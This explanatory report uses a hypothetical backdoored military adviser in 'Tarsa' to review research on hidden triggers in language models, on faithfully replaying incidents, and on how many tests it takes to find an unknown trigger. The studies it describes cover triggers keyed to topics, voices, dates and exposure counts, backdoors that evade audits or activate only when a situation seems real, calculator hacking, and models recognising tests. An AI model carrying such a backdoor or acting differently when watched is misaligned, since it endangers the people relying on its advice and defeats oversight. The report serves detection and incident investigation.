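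These scores measure the strength of a slant, so 0.48 does not mean that 48% of answers were negative. The model with the highest score, 0.61 on Biden, became much less accurate on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so anyone who tried it would have noticed that something was wrong. Virtual prompt injection left accuracy unchanged at 46%.

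Das and colleagues also tried two defences. The first retrains the suspect model to make its internal processing more consistent. This left much of the negative slant from virtual prompt injection in place and damaged the general ability of several models. The second compares the suspect model with a trusted one as the suspect model generates text, and replaces words to which it gives far too high a probability. This brought the scores much closer to normal with little loss of ability, but it requires running two models at once.

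The study has three weaknesses as evidence about Tarsa: the models are old, an AI model did the scoring, and none of the four measures tests whether the slant was limited to its topic. The evidence for a narrow topic trigger therefore comes mainly from Yan and colleagues. Neither team tested recommendations for military action, and the difference between positive and negative slants suggests that results for one kind of bias may not apply to another.

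A semantic trigger can also depend on writing style. The trigger for one set of test models in *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect tampering, is a request phrased in the style of Generation Z. In Tarsa, the equivalent might be the clipped style of naval signals. If investigators summarised the reports in plain language, the summaries would still be about the blockade but would no longer contain the trigger.

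### Speakers and accumulated state

The user's identity can be a trigger too. A text model can identify the user only from what the input states or implies, such as the deputy minister's title. A model that processes sound can also recognise a voice.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to misbehave whenever a particular person spoke, whatever the person said. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. One transcription model, Whisper-medium, produced the planted output for 90.2% of new recordings of the target and 1.7% of recordings of other people. For Parakeet, another transcription model, the rates were 97.0% and 0%. Other models were less selective. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni were triggered by about 26% and 19% of the recordings in one set from other speakers.

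The researchers also had models add or remove "not" in the target's words. If Tarsa's deputy minister had dictated the request, a remark that "we should wait" could have reached the adviser as "we should not wait". The written record would contain the altered sentence and no sign of the voice that triggered the change. A replay from the transcript would reproduce the bad advice, and investigators would blame the deputy minister's opinion unless they compared the transcript with the audio. This backdoor was easier to remove than those in the sleeper agents, since further training on clean recordings eliminated it.

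A backdoor could also activate only after it has encountered a condition many times. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a stock 10,000 times and then starts recommending the stock as part of a fraud. By then, the chatbot's users and testers have good reason to trust it. In experiments on four text-classification tasks, the paper's prototype stayed dormant for a set period and then produced the planted output about 99% of the time.

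A language model's weights do not change as people use it, so it cannot keep such a count by itself. The prototype needed an added component to store the number of exposures. If Tarsa's adviser had one, a fresh copy of the model would start counting from zero, and replaying the exact original input would not activate the backdoor. Investigators could also find the extra component when they inspect the software. Ding and colleagues tested programs that sort text into categories, so their results are weak evidence of how well this would work in an adviser that writes recommendations.

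State can build up within a single conversation without any added component, because the software usually resends the earlier messages to the model at each turn. Matsuoka lists conditions that develop over several turns as possible triggers. Investigators can reproduce these conditions only if they have saved the whole conversation in order.

### How near misses sharpen a trigger

An attacker usually wants a backdoor to activate only in the intended situation. *ToxScreen* counts this precision as part of what makes a backdoor stealthy. Which situations trigger the backdoor depends heavily on the training data. If the data pairs every blockade with advice to strike and includes no other naval situations, the model may learn to recommend strikes in any naval dispute. Adding fishing disputes and naval exercises with ordinary advice means the model has to learn what distinguishes a blockade from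 them.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measures the effect. Its models encourage a user to take extreme action for one politician, but only if the user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician. The researchers trained one model with near misses and another without them. The near misses were similar conversations in which the user's views did not meet the condition or the politician was someone else.

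| | Trained with near misses | Trained without near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Activated when the full condition held | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| Activated when the user's views did not meet the condition | 1.5% | 22.0% |
| Activated for a different politician | 0% | 19.0% |

Training on near misses almost eliminated false activations. The small fall in correct activations could be due to chance. Without near misses, most false activations for other politicians involved people politically similar to the target, so the model seems to have learned a broader category than intended.

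Training can make a backdoor's trigger very specific. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) used near misses, inputs that almost match the trigger, to train a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the subject itself. Another of their backdoors requires both a claimed federal role and a policy question. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that its backdoored models also still behaved normally on inputs close to the trigger.

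This is a problem for anyone who reconstructs a crisis approximately. Suppose the investigators have lost part of the record and write 20 versions of the Tarsa case, all just outside the trigger. If each version had an independent 22% chance of activating the backdoor, at least one would almost certainly activate it. If each had a 1.5% chance, the probability of at least one activation would be only about 26%. In practice the versions would resemble one another and tend to all activate the backdoor or all miss it, so writing more of them would help less than this calculation suggests.

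Other experiments show that learned conditions can extend beyond the topic of the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, but sometimes did when the researchers reworded the same questions to involve the sea. It gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when they asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. These questions weren't about recipes, and nobody had chosen the sea as a trigger.

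*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar leak with an invented word. The researchers trained a model to associate bad behaviour with that word, hoping to confine the behaviour to prompts containing it. The behaviour often still appeared when they replaced the word with ordinary synonyms or negated the sentence containing it, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

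These leaks would help investigators, since a rough reconstruction might still activate the backdoor. But none of the leaking models had the kind of near-miss training that made the political backdoor so precise, and investigators who have only the finished model do not know whether it had such training. They also cannot judge from the wording alone how close a reconstruction is. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied prompts that bring back behaviour which training had suppressed, and found that similarity in the model's internal activity predicted how strongly a prompt did this better than similarity in the text did. A reconstruction that looks almost identical to a human reader may therefore be a poor match for the model, and one that looks different may be a close match.

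### The attacker's difficulties

A backdoor for one future crisis is also hard to design. The attacker has to choose the condition before delivering the model, perhaps years before the crisis. A broad condition such as "any naval dispute" is likely to occur, but it will also come up in exercises, history questions and routine planning. A narrow one such as "a blockade of Tarsa's main port in March 2028" avoids those cases but may never occur, and Matsuoka notes that the backdoor can then remain inactive indefinitely.

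False activations could expose the backdoor. Suppose Tarsa's staff have 2,000 conversations a year that resemble the trigger without meeting it. At a false-activation rate of 1.5%, about 30 of these conversations would activate the backdoor, and at 22% about 440 would. The risk of exposure also depends on what the backdoor does. Staff would quickly report an adviser that printed a strange phrase, but they might interpret an occasional recommendation to strike early as a hawkish opinion.

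The backdoor may also fail when it is needed. The political backdoor activated in only about 70% of cases that met its condition, while a comparably trained fixed-string trigger activated nearly every time. A 30% chance of failure is a serious drawback if everything depends on one answer on the sixth day of a blockade. More complicated conditions may be even less reliable. Yan and colleagues expected more complex trigger scenarios to be harder to learn, but they did not test this systematically.

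An attacker can only partly reduce these risks by testing the model on simulated blockades before delivery, because the real crisis will involve different reports and a system prompt that the attacker may never have seen. Once the model is running on a closed government network, the attacker probably cannot test it again. The government might also replace it with a newer model before the crisis begins.

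Other training can weaken the backdoor even if no one knows it exists. When Yan and colleagues added unbiased examples about Biden to the tampered training data, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%. The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues trained survived later safety training, but that training was not designed to teach the models about the trigger's subject. Fine-tuning Tarsa's adviser on sound advice about blockades might weaken a blockade trigger more than general safety training would.

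An attacker who also controls the crisis has a much easier task. Velmar's government could decide in advance when to begin the blockade and which port to close, then choose a trigger to match. The attack would still work only if Tarsa were using the tampered model that day and someone there asked it for advice.

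## What a replay loses from the original event

Suppose the Tarsa investigators rerun the case in May 2028. They copy the deputy minister's question, the news feed and the system prompt from the record and send them to the same model. The model may still receive a different input, because the software around it adds text that the investigators may never see.

### The date that the software inserts

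A chat template is code, shipped with a model, that arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results into the single text that the model reads. Many templates write the current date near the top. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found such templates in open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI. With most of them, the model receives a different text when the same conversation is sent on a different day.

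The researchers measured the effect on six models, using four benchmarks that cover factual knowledge, school mathematics, programming and instruction following. To exclude chance, they made each model choose the most probable next piece of text at every step and kept the rest of the setup the same. When they also fixed the date, every rerun matched the earlier answers byte for byte, so any difference between answers given under two dates was due to the date.

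Researchers put nine different dates between 2024 and 2026 in prompts for questions whose correct answers did not depend on the date, then compared the results for every pair of dates. In the median combination of model and benchmark, 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and in the most sensitive one 23.7% did. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of requests the computer processes together. One model, for example, wrongly answered that an equation had no solution when its prompt contained the date 10 February 2025, but found the solution when the date was 12 February.

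The overall scores typically moved by only about 2 percentage points, because the questions that went from right to wrong largely cancelled out those that went from wrong to right. Investigators who checked their replay by comparing the model's average scores would therefore miss most of these changes.

Standard testing software doesn't prevent the problem. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used packages and leaderboards for testing models, and none fixes the date by default. They also read 16 research papers whose experiments used templates that insert the date into the prompt. Thirteen reported the type of graphics processor, but none reported the date in the prompt.

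Investigators can't work out which date a model's input contained from the run date alone. The Llama 3.1 template uses 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another date. The researchers found that default date in prompts logged during a 27 September 2024 run on one public leaderboard. The Mistral and IBM templates put the date in a default system prompt, which is replaced when a customer writes its own. If Tarsa's adviser used such a model and the investigators left out the ministry's system prompt, the replay would lose the ministry's instructions and add a date that the original input didn't contain.

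This matters most if the backdoor depends on the date, like the one in the sleeper-agent experiment. If the template inserts a date in May, a trigger confined to March 2028 would not fire, even though the investigators have edited nothing. They can prevent this by setting the template's date to 9 March or, if the template has no date setting, by writing that date into the text themselves.

They might then find that the model recommends a strike in 90% of runs dated 9 March but in far fewer of those dated in May. That would suggest a date trigger but wouldn't prove one. Zahran and colleagues implanted no backdoor in their six models, yet the answers of all six depended on the date.

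An innocent date effect is especially likely in a case chosen for investigation because it went wrong. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 jailbreaks, prompts that had got past one model's safety training on a particular date. With the original date, all 786 worked again. On each of eight other plausible dates, between 68% and 85% worked. Just over half failed on at least one of the eight, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A bad answer that disappears on one other date is therefore weak evidence of a trigger. Advice that appeared on every date in March and on none outside it would be much harder to explain as ordinary sensitivity to dates.

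These were fairly small models, and none of the tests asked for military advice, so the investigators would have to measure how sensitive Tarsa's adviser is to dates instead of using the 6.6% figure.

### Snapshots that agree with one another and are still wrong

An adviser that uses tools depends on more than its text input, so the operator may also save a snapshot, a copy of the software's state at a particular moment. The operator can check a snapshot by restoring it several times and comparing the copies' behavior, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copies can match one another perfectly and still differ from the original run.

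The researchers used a simulated environment where a fixed script made the tool calls, with no AI model involved. Each call had a 5% chance of failing in one version of the test and a 20% chance in another. The researchers took snapshots in 24 states, restored each one five times and let the script continue. The five restored runs agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

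The cause was that the snapshots did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. A program usually draws these numbers from a long fixed sequence selected by a number called the seed. The researchers had supplied the right seed, but each copy started again from the same point in the sequence, so all five had the same tool failures as one another but often different ones from the original. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, the restored runs matched the original in all 24 states at both failure rates.

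The script kept retrying failed calls until they worked, so its final result was the same in every condition. Anyone who checked only that result would have thought the replay was perfect. A language model might instead continue without retrying a failed call. Suppose the search of intelligence reports failed on 9 March and Tarsa's adviser wrote its recommendation without seeing that mediators were on their way. In a replay where the search worked, the model might give calmer advice, and the investigators could wrongly attribute the difference to chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often such failures change a model's behaviour.

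Restoring saved files can also fail without warning. In a second simulated environment, the researchers replaced a database with the saved version, but the software kept using a copy in memory. It gave no error message, and the researchers found the problem only by checking the restored contents.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from a replay should first report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nothing has been edited. The reference must be the original run or a separate reconstruction made by repeating the recorded steps. Comparing the restored copies only with one another would have missed the error in the random numbers.

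The kind of certificate investigators need depends on their claim. A pathwise certificate shows that the rerun follows the same steps as the reference when both use the same random draws. A distributional certificate shows that results occur at the same rates in both, within a margin the investigators set in advance. The Tarsa investigators compare strike rates, so they need a distributional certificate.

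A pathwise certificate may be impossible if an outside company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, but it shows that sending the same request and seed does not guarantee the same answer.

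The distributional certificate is hard to apply in Tarsa because the investigators have only one original answer, so they cannot know how often the model would have recommended a strike on 9 March. They could instead rerun 1,000 routine questions that staff asked the adviser that week. If the model refused, searched or recommended action at different rates in the rerun than in the logs, the replay would be faulty.

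Matching rates would be weaker evidence, because a certificate covers only the kind of situation used to measure it. An adviser replayed without the alert level might still answer questions about fuel stocks correctly.

### What happened when OpenAI replayed real conversations

OpenAI has made this kind of comparison using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave in public use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

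The simulation worked fairly well. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

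To find out why, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so a difference in the rates pointed to the replay. Differences caused by the replay accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfectly faithful replay.

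Nobody had implanted calculator hacking as a backdoor, yet most of it disappeared in an imperfect replay. If a replay in Tarsa reduced the strike rate by the same factor, 90% would become about 4%, close to the 3% rate without a trigger. The factor could be much smaller for a different behaviour, but the investigators can't assume that without measuring it.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. In May 2028, a live search of Tarsa's intelligence reports would return accounts of the disastrous strike, so the model would be advising with hindsight. Saved search results avoid this only while the model requests the same things in the rerun as it did originally. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 calls in the reruns had diverged from the original run.

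Williams and colleagues addressed this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They had a second model supply the tool results for the new run, and gave it the original session, the files as they stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judging model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judging model did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

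The equivalent in Tarsa would be a copy of the intelligence archive as it stood when the deputy minister asked for advice. The adviser could then run new searches without finding reports from after the strike. Read-only access to the current archive would not be enough, because the adviser could still find those later reports.

Replaying past conversations is much less useful for finding a crisis trigger before the crisis happens. Williams and colleagues note that their method finds only failures that occur in the conversations they replay. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. A larger sample would improve those odds only if the situation that activates the trigger occurs somewhere in the traffic.

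Suppose Tarsa's government had replayed every conversation from 2027 and none of them concerned a blockade. A backdoor triggered by a blockade would have stayed inactive, however many times the conversations were replayed. Even if staff had asked hypothetical questions about blockades, the replay would still have missed a backdoor that needed this particular crisis or the date it happened. Williams and colleagues also warn that world events change what people ask a model, so even an accurate forecast applies only to traffic like the sample.

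After the event, the investigators have only one conversation from the crisis. To learn whether the model would urge a strike in other blockades, they must invent some, and the model may recognise an invented crisis as a test.

### When a replay looks like a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A backdoor could depend on it, for example by activating only when a crisis appears to be real. A replay that looked like an exercise would then never activate the backdoor, no matter how many times it was run. Models without a backdoor can also become more cautious when tested, as those in Chupilkin's war experiment did when told that they were being tested.

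Williams and colleagues compared signs of evaluation awareness in real use of GPT-5.2 with those in traditional tests.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80%, in alignment tests |
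| The model's reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The tests often had obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The simulated deployments began with real conversations, and all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is a strong reason to replay the Tarsa record itself instead of writing a new scenario about a blockade.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that the realism can last beyond a single reply. They cut off real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. An AI judge then compared the results with other real sessions. It judged the continued sessions more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that a model had invented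 from the start.

In 900 continued sessions, no model said outright that it was being tested, and only five seemed unsure. One of the five noticed that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". An edit to the Tarsa record could reveal the replay in the same way, for instance if the investigators replaced a real ship's name with one that did not fit the rest of the feed.

Unrealistic tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which a model criticises and revises simulated tests. The revised tests were harder to distinguish from real use, but they produced less concerning behaviour. An artificial crisis in Tarsa could therefore exaggerate or conceal the adviser's tendency to recommend force.

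Most of this evidence comes from ordinary conversations and coding. A request for advice about attacking another country's navy may look like a test however realistic the details are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute separate suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in a carefully built simulation, the best model could distinguish the results from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

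The models were much better at recognising tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. They often gave the situation's high stakes and sensitivity as their reason. When they could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The researchers suggest that this suspicion may be unavoidable because people seldom use models for such tasks.

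Investigators replaying an incident may need to preserve any suspicion that the task itself caused. The deputy minister's real request was just as serious as the replayed one, so the adviser may also have suspected an exercise on 9 March. Perhaps it recommended a strike partly because it thought no real ships or sailors were involved. A replay distorts the result if it makes the model more or less suspicious than it was originally, and an edit that makes the crisis calmer may change the model's suspicion as well as the content.

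Telling the model that the crisis is real might not stop it from treating the replay as a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell models they were in real use, but the models still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and references to earlier work, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. Models that reasoned at length were also more likely to classify interactions as evaluations than versions that answered directly.

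Baek and colleagues asked the models to decide whether they were being evaluated, which may have raised a suspicion they would not otherwise have had. The result still gives the Tarsa investigators a reason not to add an announcement to the system prompt or rewrite the deputy minister's question in their own style.

A strong trigger would still be detectable if the model classified only some replays as tests. Suppose the backdoor works only when the model classifies the crisis as real, so that the strike rate is 90% in those replays and 3% in the rest. If s is the share of replays classified as tests, the overall strike rate is 90% × (1 − s) + 3% × s. This is about 77% if s is 15% and about 42% if s is 55%, both far above the 3% expected without a trigger. The rate would fall close to 3% only if the model classified nearly every replay as a test.

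Even correct details can make a model suspicious. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 believed a software maintainer was simulated, after a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. In one of its rarer arguments, the model treated consistent mid-2026 dates across several independent sources as a sign of an artificial world. The investigators rejected this argument because consistent sources are evidence against a simulation. When they had models investigate whether the maintainer was real, using simulated tool results that matched the original records, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated in every run, while other models often said the person was real.

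The investigators should still restore 9 March 2028 as the date throughout the Tarsa record, because the adviser's original inputs contained that date. But they cannot assume that the adviser will treat the crisis as real just because the record is consistent.

A model that never mentions a test may still suspect that the situation isn't genuine. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it studied, internal activity differed to some degree between evaluation prompts and ordinary ones. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their tests but acknowledge that a model might "await some other trigger".

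### What an incident record must hold

The quality of the replay depends on what the operator saved before anyone knew there would be an investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information needed to reconstruct an AI agent's actions, including its complete inputs, exact version, sampling settings and random seeds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with 23 experts, adds items such as the origin of outside data and every change to the agent's memory. The table combines these requirements with the ways a replay can fail.

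| Part of the record | What it should hold in the blockade case | What a replay could lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model input | The exact text after the software assembled it, including the date | A date or other text that the template inserted |
| News feed | Every report in full and in order, with its source and arrival time | A topic, a total length or clues to the date |
| Intelligence archive | All searchable reports as they stood at the time of the request | Search results without hindsight |
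| Tool activity | Every call, its result and any failure | What the model knew when it gave its advice |
| Model | A copy of the weights, with a history of fine-tuning and compression | The backdoor itself, if an update removed or weakened it |
| Surrounding software | The chat template, filters and tool permissions, with their versions | Conditions that reached the model through the software |
| Randomness | The sampling settings, the seed and the position in the random sequence | An exact match with the original run, where one is possible |
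| User | The deputy minister's role, and the audio if the request was spoken | A trigger tied to a rank or a voice |
| Conversation and memory | All earlier messages, and confirmation that the adviser stored nothing else | A condition that built up over time |
| Model output | The full recommendation and any reasoning before it | Signs that the model suspected an exercise |
| Routine conversations | A sample from the same week, with inputs and answers | A reference for the replay certificate |

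Links to the news reports are a poor substitute for saved copies, because a publisher may later correct or delete a report. The investigators also need to trace every report to its source, because Tarsa's adviser might have accepted a false one about Velmar's fleet. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) studied models that make forecasts from recent news and found that a single invented article could change their predictions. Shown one article at a time, the models could not reliably tell invented events from real ones that had happened after their training.

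Filling gaps in the feed with newly written reports has a drawback, because they may stand out from the genuine ones. In the same study, models that were told exactly one of five articles was false picked it out in 94% of cases, although a model without that warning might not look for a false report.

The operator also has to protect the record from alteration. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tamper-proof storage for the full input, because manipulated material may exist only briefly. They also warn that a compromised agent could change its own logs. Tarsa's adviser has no tool for doing so, but someone who could plant a backdoor might also have access to the software around the model. A separate system that the adviser's supplier does not control should therefore write the log.

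Many operators delete records too soon. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange to have none kept. Under a 30-day rule, the record of 9 March would disappear on 8 April, before the investigators began their replay in May. The European Union's AI Act requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even six months may be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually.

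An organisation may also be unable to save everything it needs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that those who deploy a model cannot always monitor what users enter, and that extensive logging creates privacy risks. A government that runs an adviser on its own network has more control, but its complete log would contain some of its most sensitive intelligence. Tarsa could limit that risk by encrypting the log and requiring several officials to approve access.

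The adviser's weights need the same protection as the log. If Tarsa replaces its adviser after the disaster and deletes the old model, the investigators can still read what the adviser said, but they can no longer replay its inputs through that model.

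## How many replays it takes to find an unknown condition

With a complete record and a saved copy of the model, the Tarsa investigators can rerun the case, but they still have to work out which part of it to change. Suppose they don't suspect any particular condition, so they list five possible values for each of the eight parts of the input, such as five dates, five alert levels and five versions of the news feed. One of the five values for each part is neutral, such as a date in peacetime or a feed with no military news.

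Eight parts with five values each give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. If a run takes 30 seconds, a hundred copies of the model could run every combination once in about a day and a half. But at the 3% rate assumed for a model with no active trigger, those runs would produce about 11,700 strike recommendations by chance alone. With ten values for each part, there would be 100 million combinations.

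One shortcut is to start from an input in which every part is neutral and change one part at a time. Each part has four other values, so this takes only 32 variants. Replaying them will find a trigger that depends on a single listed value, such as an alert level of four, but will miss any trigger that requires non-neutral values in two parts, such as a blockade and an alert level of four, because each variant changes only one part.

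### Covering combinations without trying them all

Software testers have the same problem, because a program may fail only when several settings coincide. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many settings a failure usually involves. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two settings caused most failures, and progressively fewer involved three or more. A program with a two-setting fault might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six settings.

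Testers can therefore skip most complete combinations, as long as every small combination appears in some test. A covering array is a list of tests with this property. For example, if four parts of the Tarsa record have two values each, there are 16 complete combinations, but five replays can cover every pair of values.

| Replay | Date | Alert level | Deputy minister's remark | Requested format |
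|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May | One | Absent | Open |
| 2 | May | Four | Present | Single recommendation |
| 3 | March | One | Present | Single recommendation |
| 4 | March | Four | Absent | Single recommendation |
| 5 | March | Four | Present | Open |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. NIST notes that an array of this kind needs at least five rows.

The full problem has 5³ × 56 = 7,000 three-part combinations, because there are 56 ways to choose three parts out of eight. Each replay contains 56 of these combinations, one for each choice of parts, so at least 7,000 ÷ 56 = 125 replays are necessary. A design with only 125 replays would have to include each combination exactly once. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a standard construction that achieves this for up to six parts with five values each, but the Tarsa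 record has eight parts. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives the following limits for eight parts.

| What the replays must cover | Number of such combinations | Proved minimum number of replays | Best design known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 700 | 29 | 33 |
| Every three-part combination | 7,000 | 145 | 185 |
| Every four-part combination | 43,750 | 675 | 1,245 |
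| Every five-part combination | 175,000 | 3,130 | 5,954 |
| Every six-part combination | 437,500 | 15,630 | 27,717 |

Adding parts requires few extra replays. The table that Colbourn and colleagues compiled also gives 185 replays for three-part coverage of ten parts. Adding values to a part requires many more, and NIST advises testers to use fewer than about ten values for each setting. If the investigators wanted to try every day of a year as the date, they would need at least 365 × 5 × 5 = 9,125 replays to cover all three-part combinations.

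These designs assume that a failure appears every time its conditions hold, but the invented trigger in Tarsa produces a strike recommendation in only 90% of runs. The investigators could run each of the 185 inputs three times and flag any that led to a strike recommendation at least twice. This would flag an input containing the trigger 97% of the time, and two complete searches would produce about one false alarm on average. The search would take 555 runs, plus a few more to check the flagged inputs.

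The investigators would still have 92 possible explanations for a flagged input, because it contains 8 single values, 28 pairs and 56 three-part combinations. They could rule out any that also appeared in inputs with a low strike rate. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes locating arrays, which add enough tests that the pattern of failures identifies the responsible combination.

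The case for stopping at three or even six parts is weaker for backdoors than for ordinary software. NIST's evidence concerns accidental faults, whereas an attacker can choose how many conditions to combine and may know how testers work. However, each extra condition makes the backdoor less likely to activate in the real crisis.

No design, however large, covers a value that nobody listed. Suppose the backdoor activates only when the news feed names a particular mediator, and none of the five feeds does. The investigators could run all 390,625 combinations and find nothing. Testers of ordinary software can check their list by measuring how much of the code their tests ran. If large parts never ran, NIST advises them to revise the values. A language model's behaviour does not come from separate branches of code, so the Tarsa investigators cannot check their list this way.

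### Searching at random

Testers usually combine covering arrays with random sampling, because a fault may depend on more settings than the array covers. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends this for driving systems that include neural networks.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how long a random search takes. Let ε be the probability that a randomly drawn input meets the trigger condition. The probability of missing the condition in all of m independent draws is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is never more than e^(−mε). To keep this below a chosen failure probability, η, it is enough to have

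m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

If one input in 10,000 meets the condition (ε = 0.0001) and the investigators accept a 5% chance of missing it (η = 0.05), they need about 30,000 random draws. That rate falls between two cases on the Tarsa list: a trigger that requires particular values of five parts, which would occur in one random combination in 3,125, and one that requires six, which would occur in one in 15,625. For a three-part trigger, the investigators would need about 373 random draws to have a 95% chance of meeting it. The covering array is certain to include it and takes 185 replays, roughly half as many.

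Investigators could replay an input containing the trigger and not notice, because the adviser sometimes recommends a strike without it. At the assumed rates, 30,000 random replays would include about three with the trigger present and about 900 in which the adviser recommended a strike by chance. The investigators would have to rerun all of these inputs to tell them apart. Because an active trigger sometimes fails to produce a strike recommendation, they could draw 33,300 inputs, run each once, and then rerun the thousand or so that led to a strike recommendation ten times each. That takes about 43,000 runs in total.

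The order of testing greatly affects how many runs are needed. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) gives a formula for a simpler procedure that tests every sampled candidate the same number of times. At these rates, the formula calls for nearly 1.5 million runs to guarantee the same 95% chance of success.

ε depends on where the investigators draw their inputs from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A customer in a snowy region would encounter snow on almost every trip, though the testers rarely saw it. Similarly, 30,000 uneventful replays of routine questions would be little evidence of how the adviser answers questions about a blockade.

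### Limits on any search from outside

Srivastava proves limits that apply to any testing method the investigators could use with only black-box access, meaning they can query the model but can't inspect its weights or internal activity.

The passive bound covers testers who draw their inputs at random from a fixed collection and then estimate how badly the model will behave in real use. Let δ be the probability that the trigger is active in real use, and let L be the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary behaviour. For at least one of two models, a safe one and a backdoored one, the average error of the estimate must satisfy

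Error ≥ (δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

In Tarsa, L is 0.87, the gap between strike rates of 90% and 3%. If every request during a blockade activates the backdoor, δ is 1. With ε at 0.0001, 1,000 tests leave an average error of at least 20 percentage points in the estimated strike rate, and 30,000 tests lower this minimum to about 1 point. Unless a test includes the trigger, the two models give the same answers, so the testers cannot tell whether the rate is 3% or 90%. If they guessed halfway between, they would be wrong by 43.5 points either way, so the bound understates the difficulty.

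The adaptive bound covers testers who choose each query in the light of the earlier answers:

Error ≥ (εL / 4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers and 1,000 queries, this comes to only about 0.002 percentage points. It is so small because the backdoor in the proof is as rare in real use as in testing. More importantly, the result shows that testers have at most an mε probability of hitting the trigger, or 10% after 1,000 queries, however cleverly they choose their queries.

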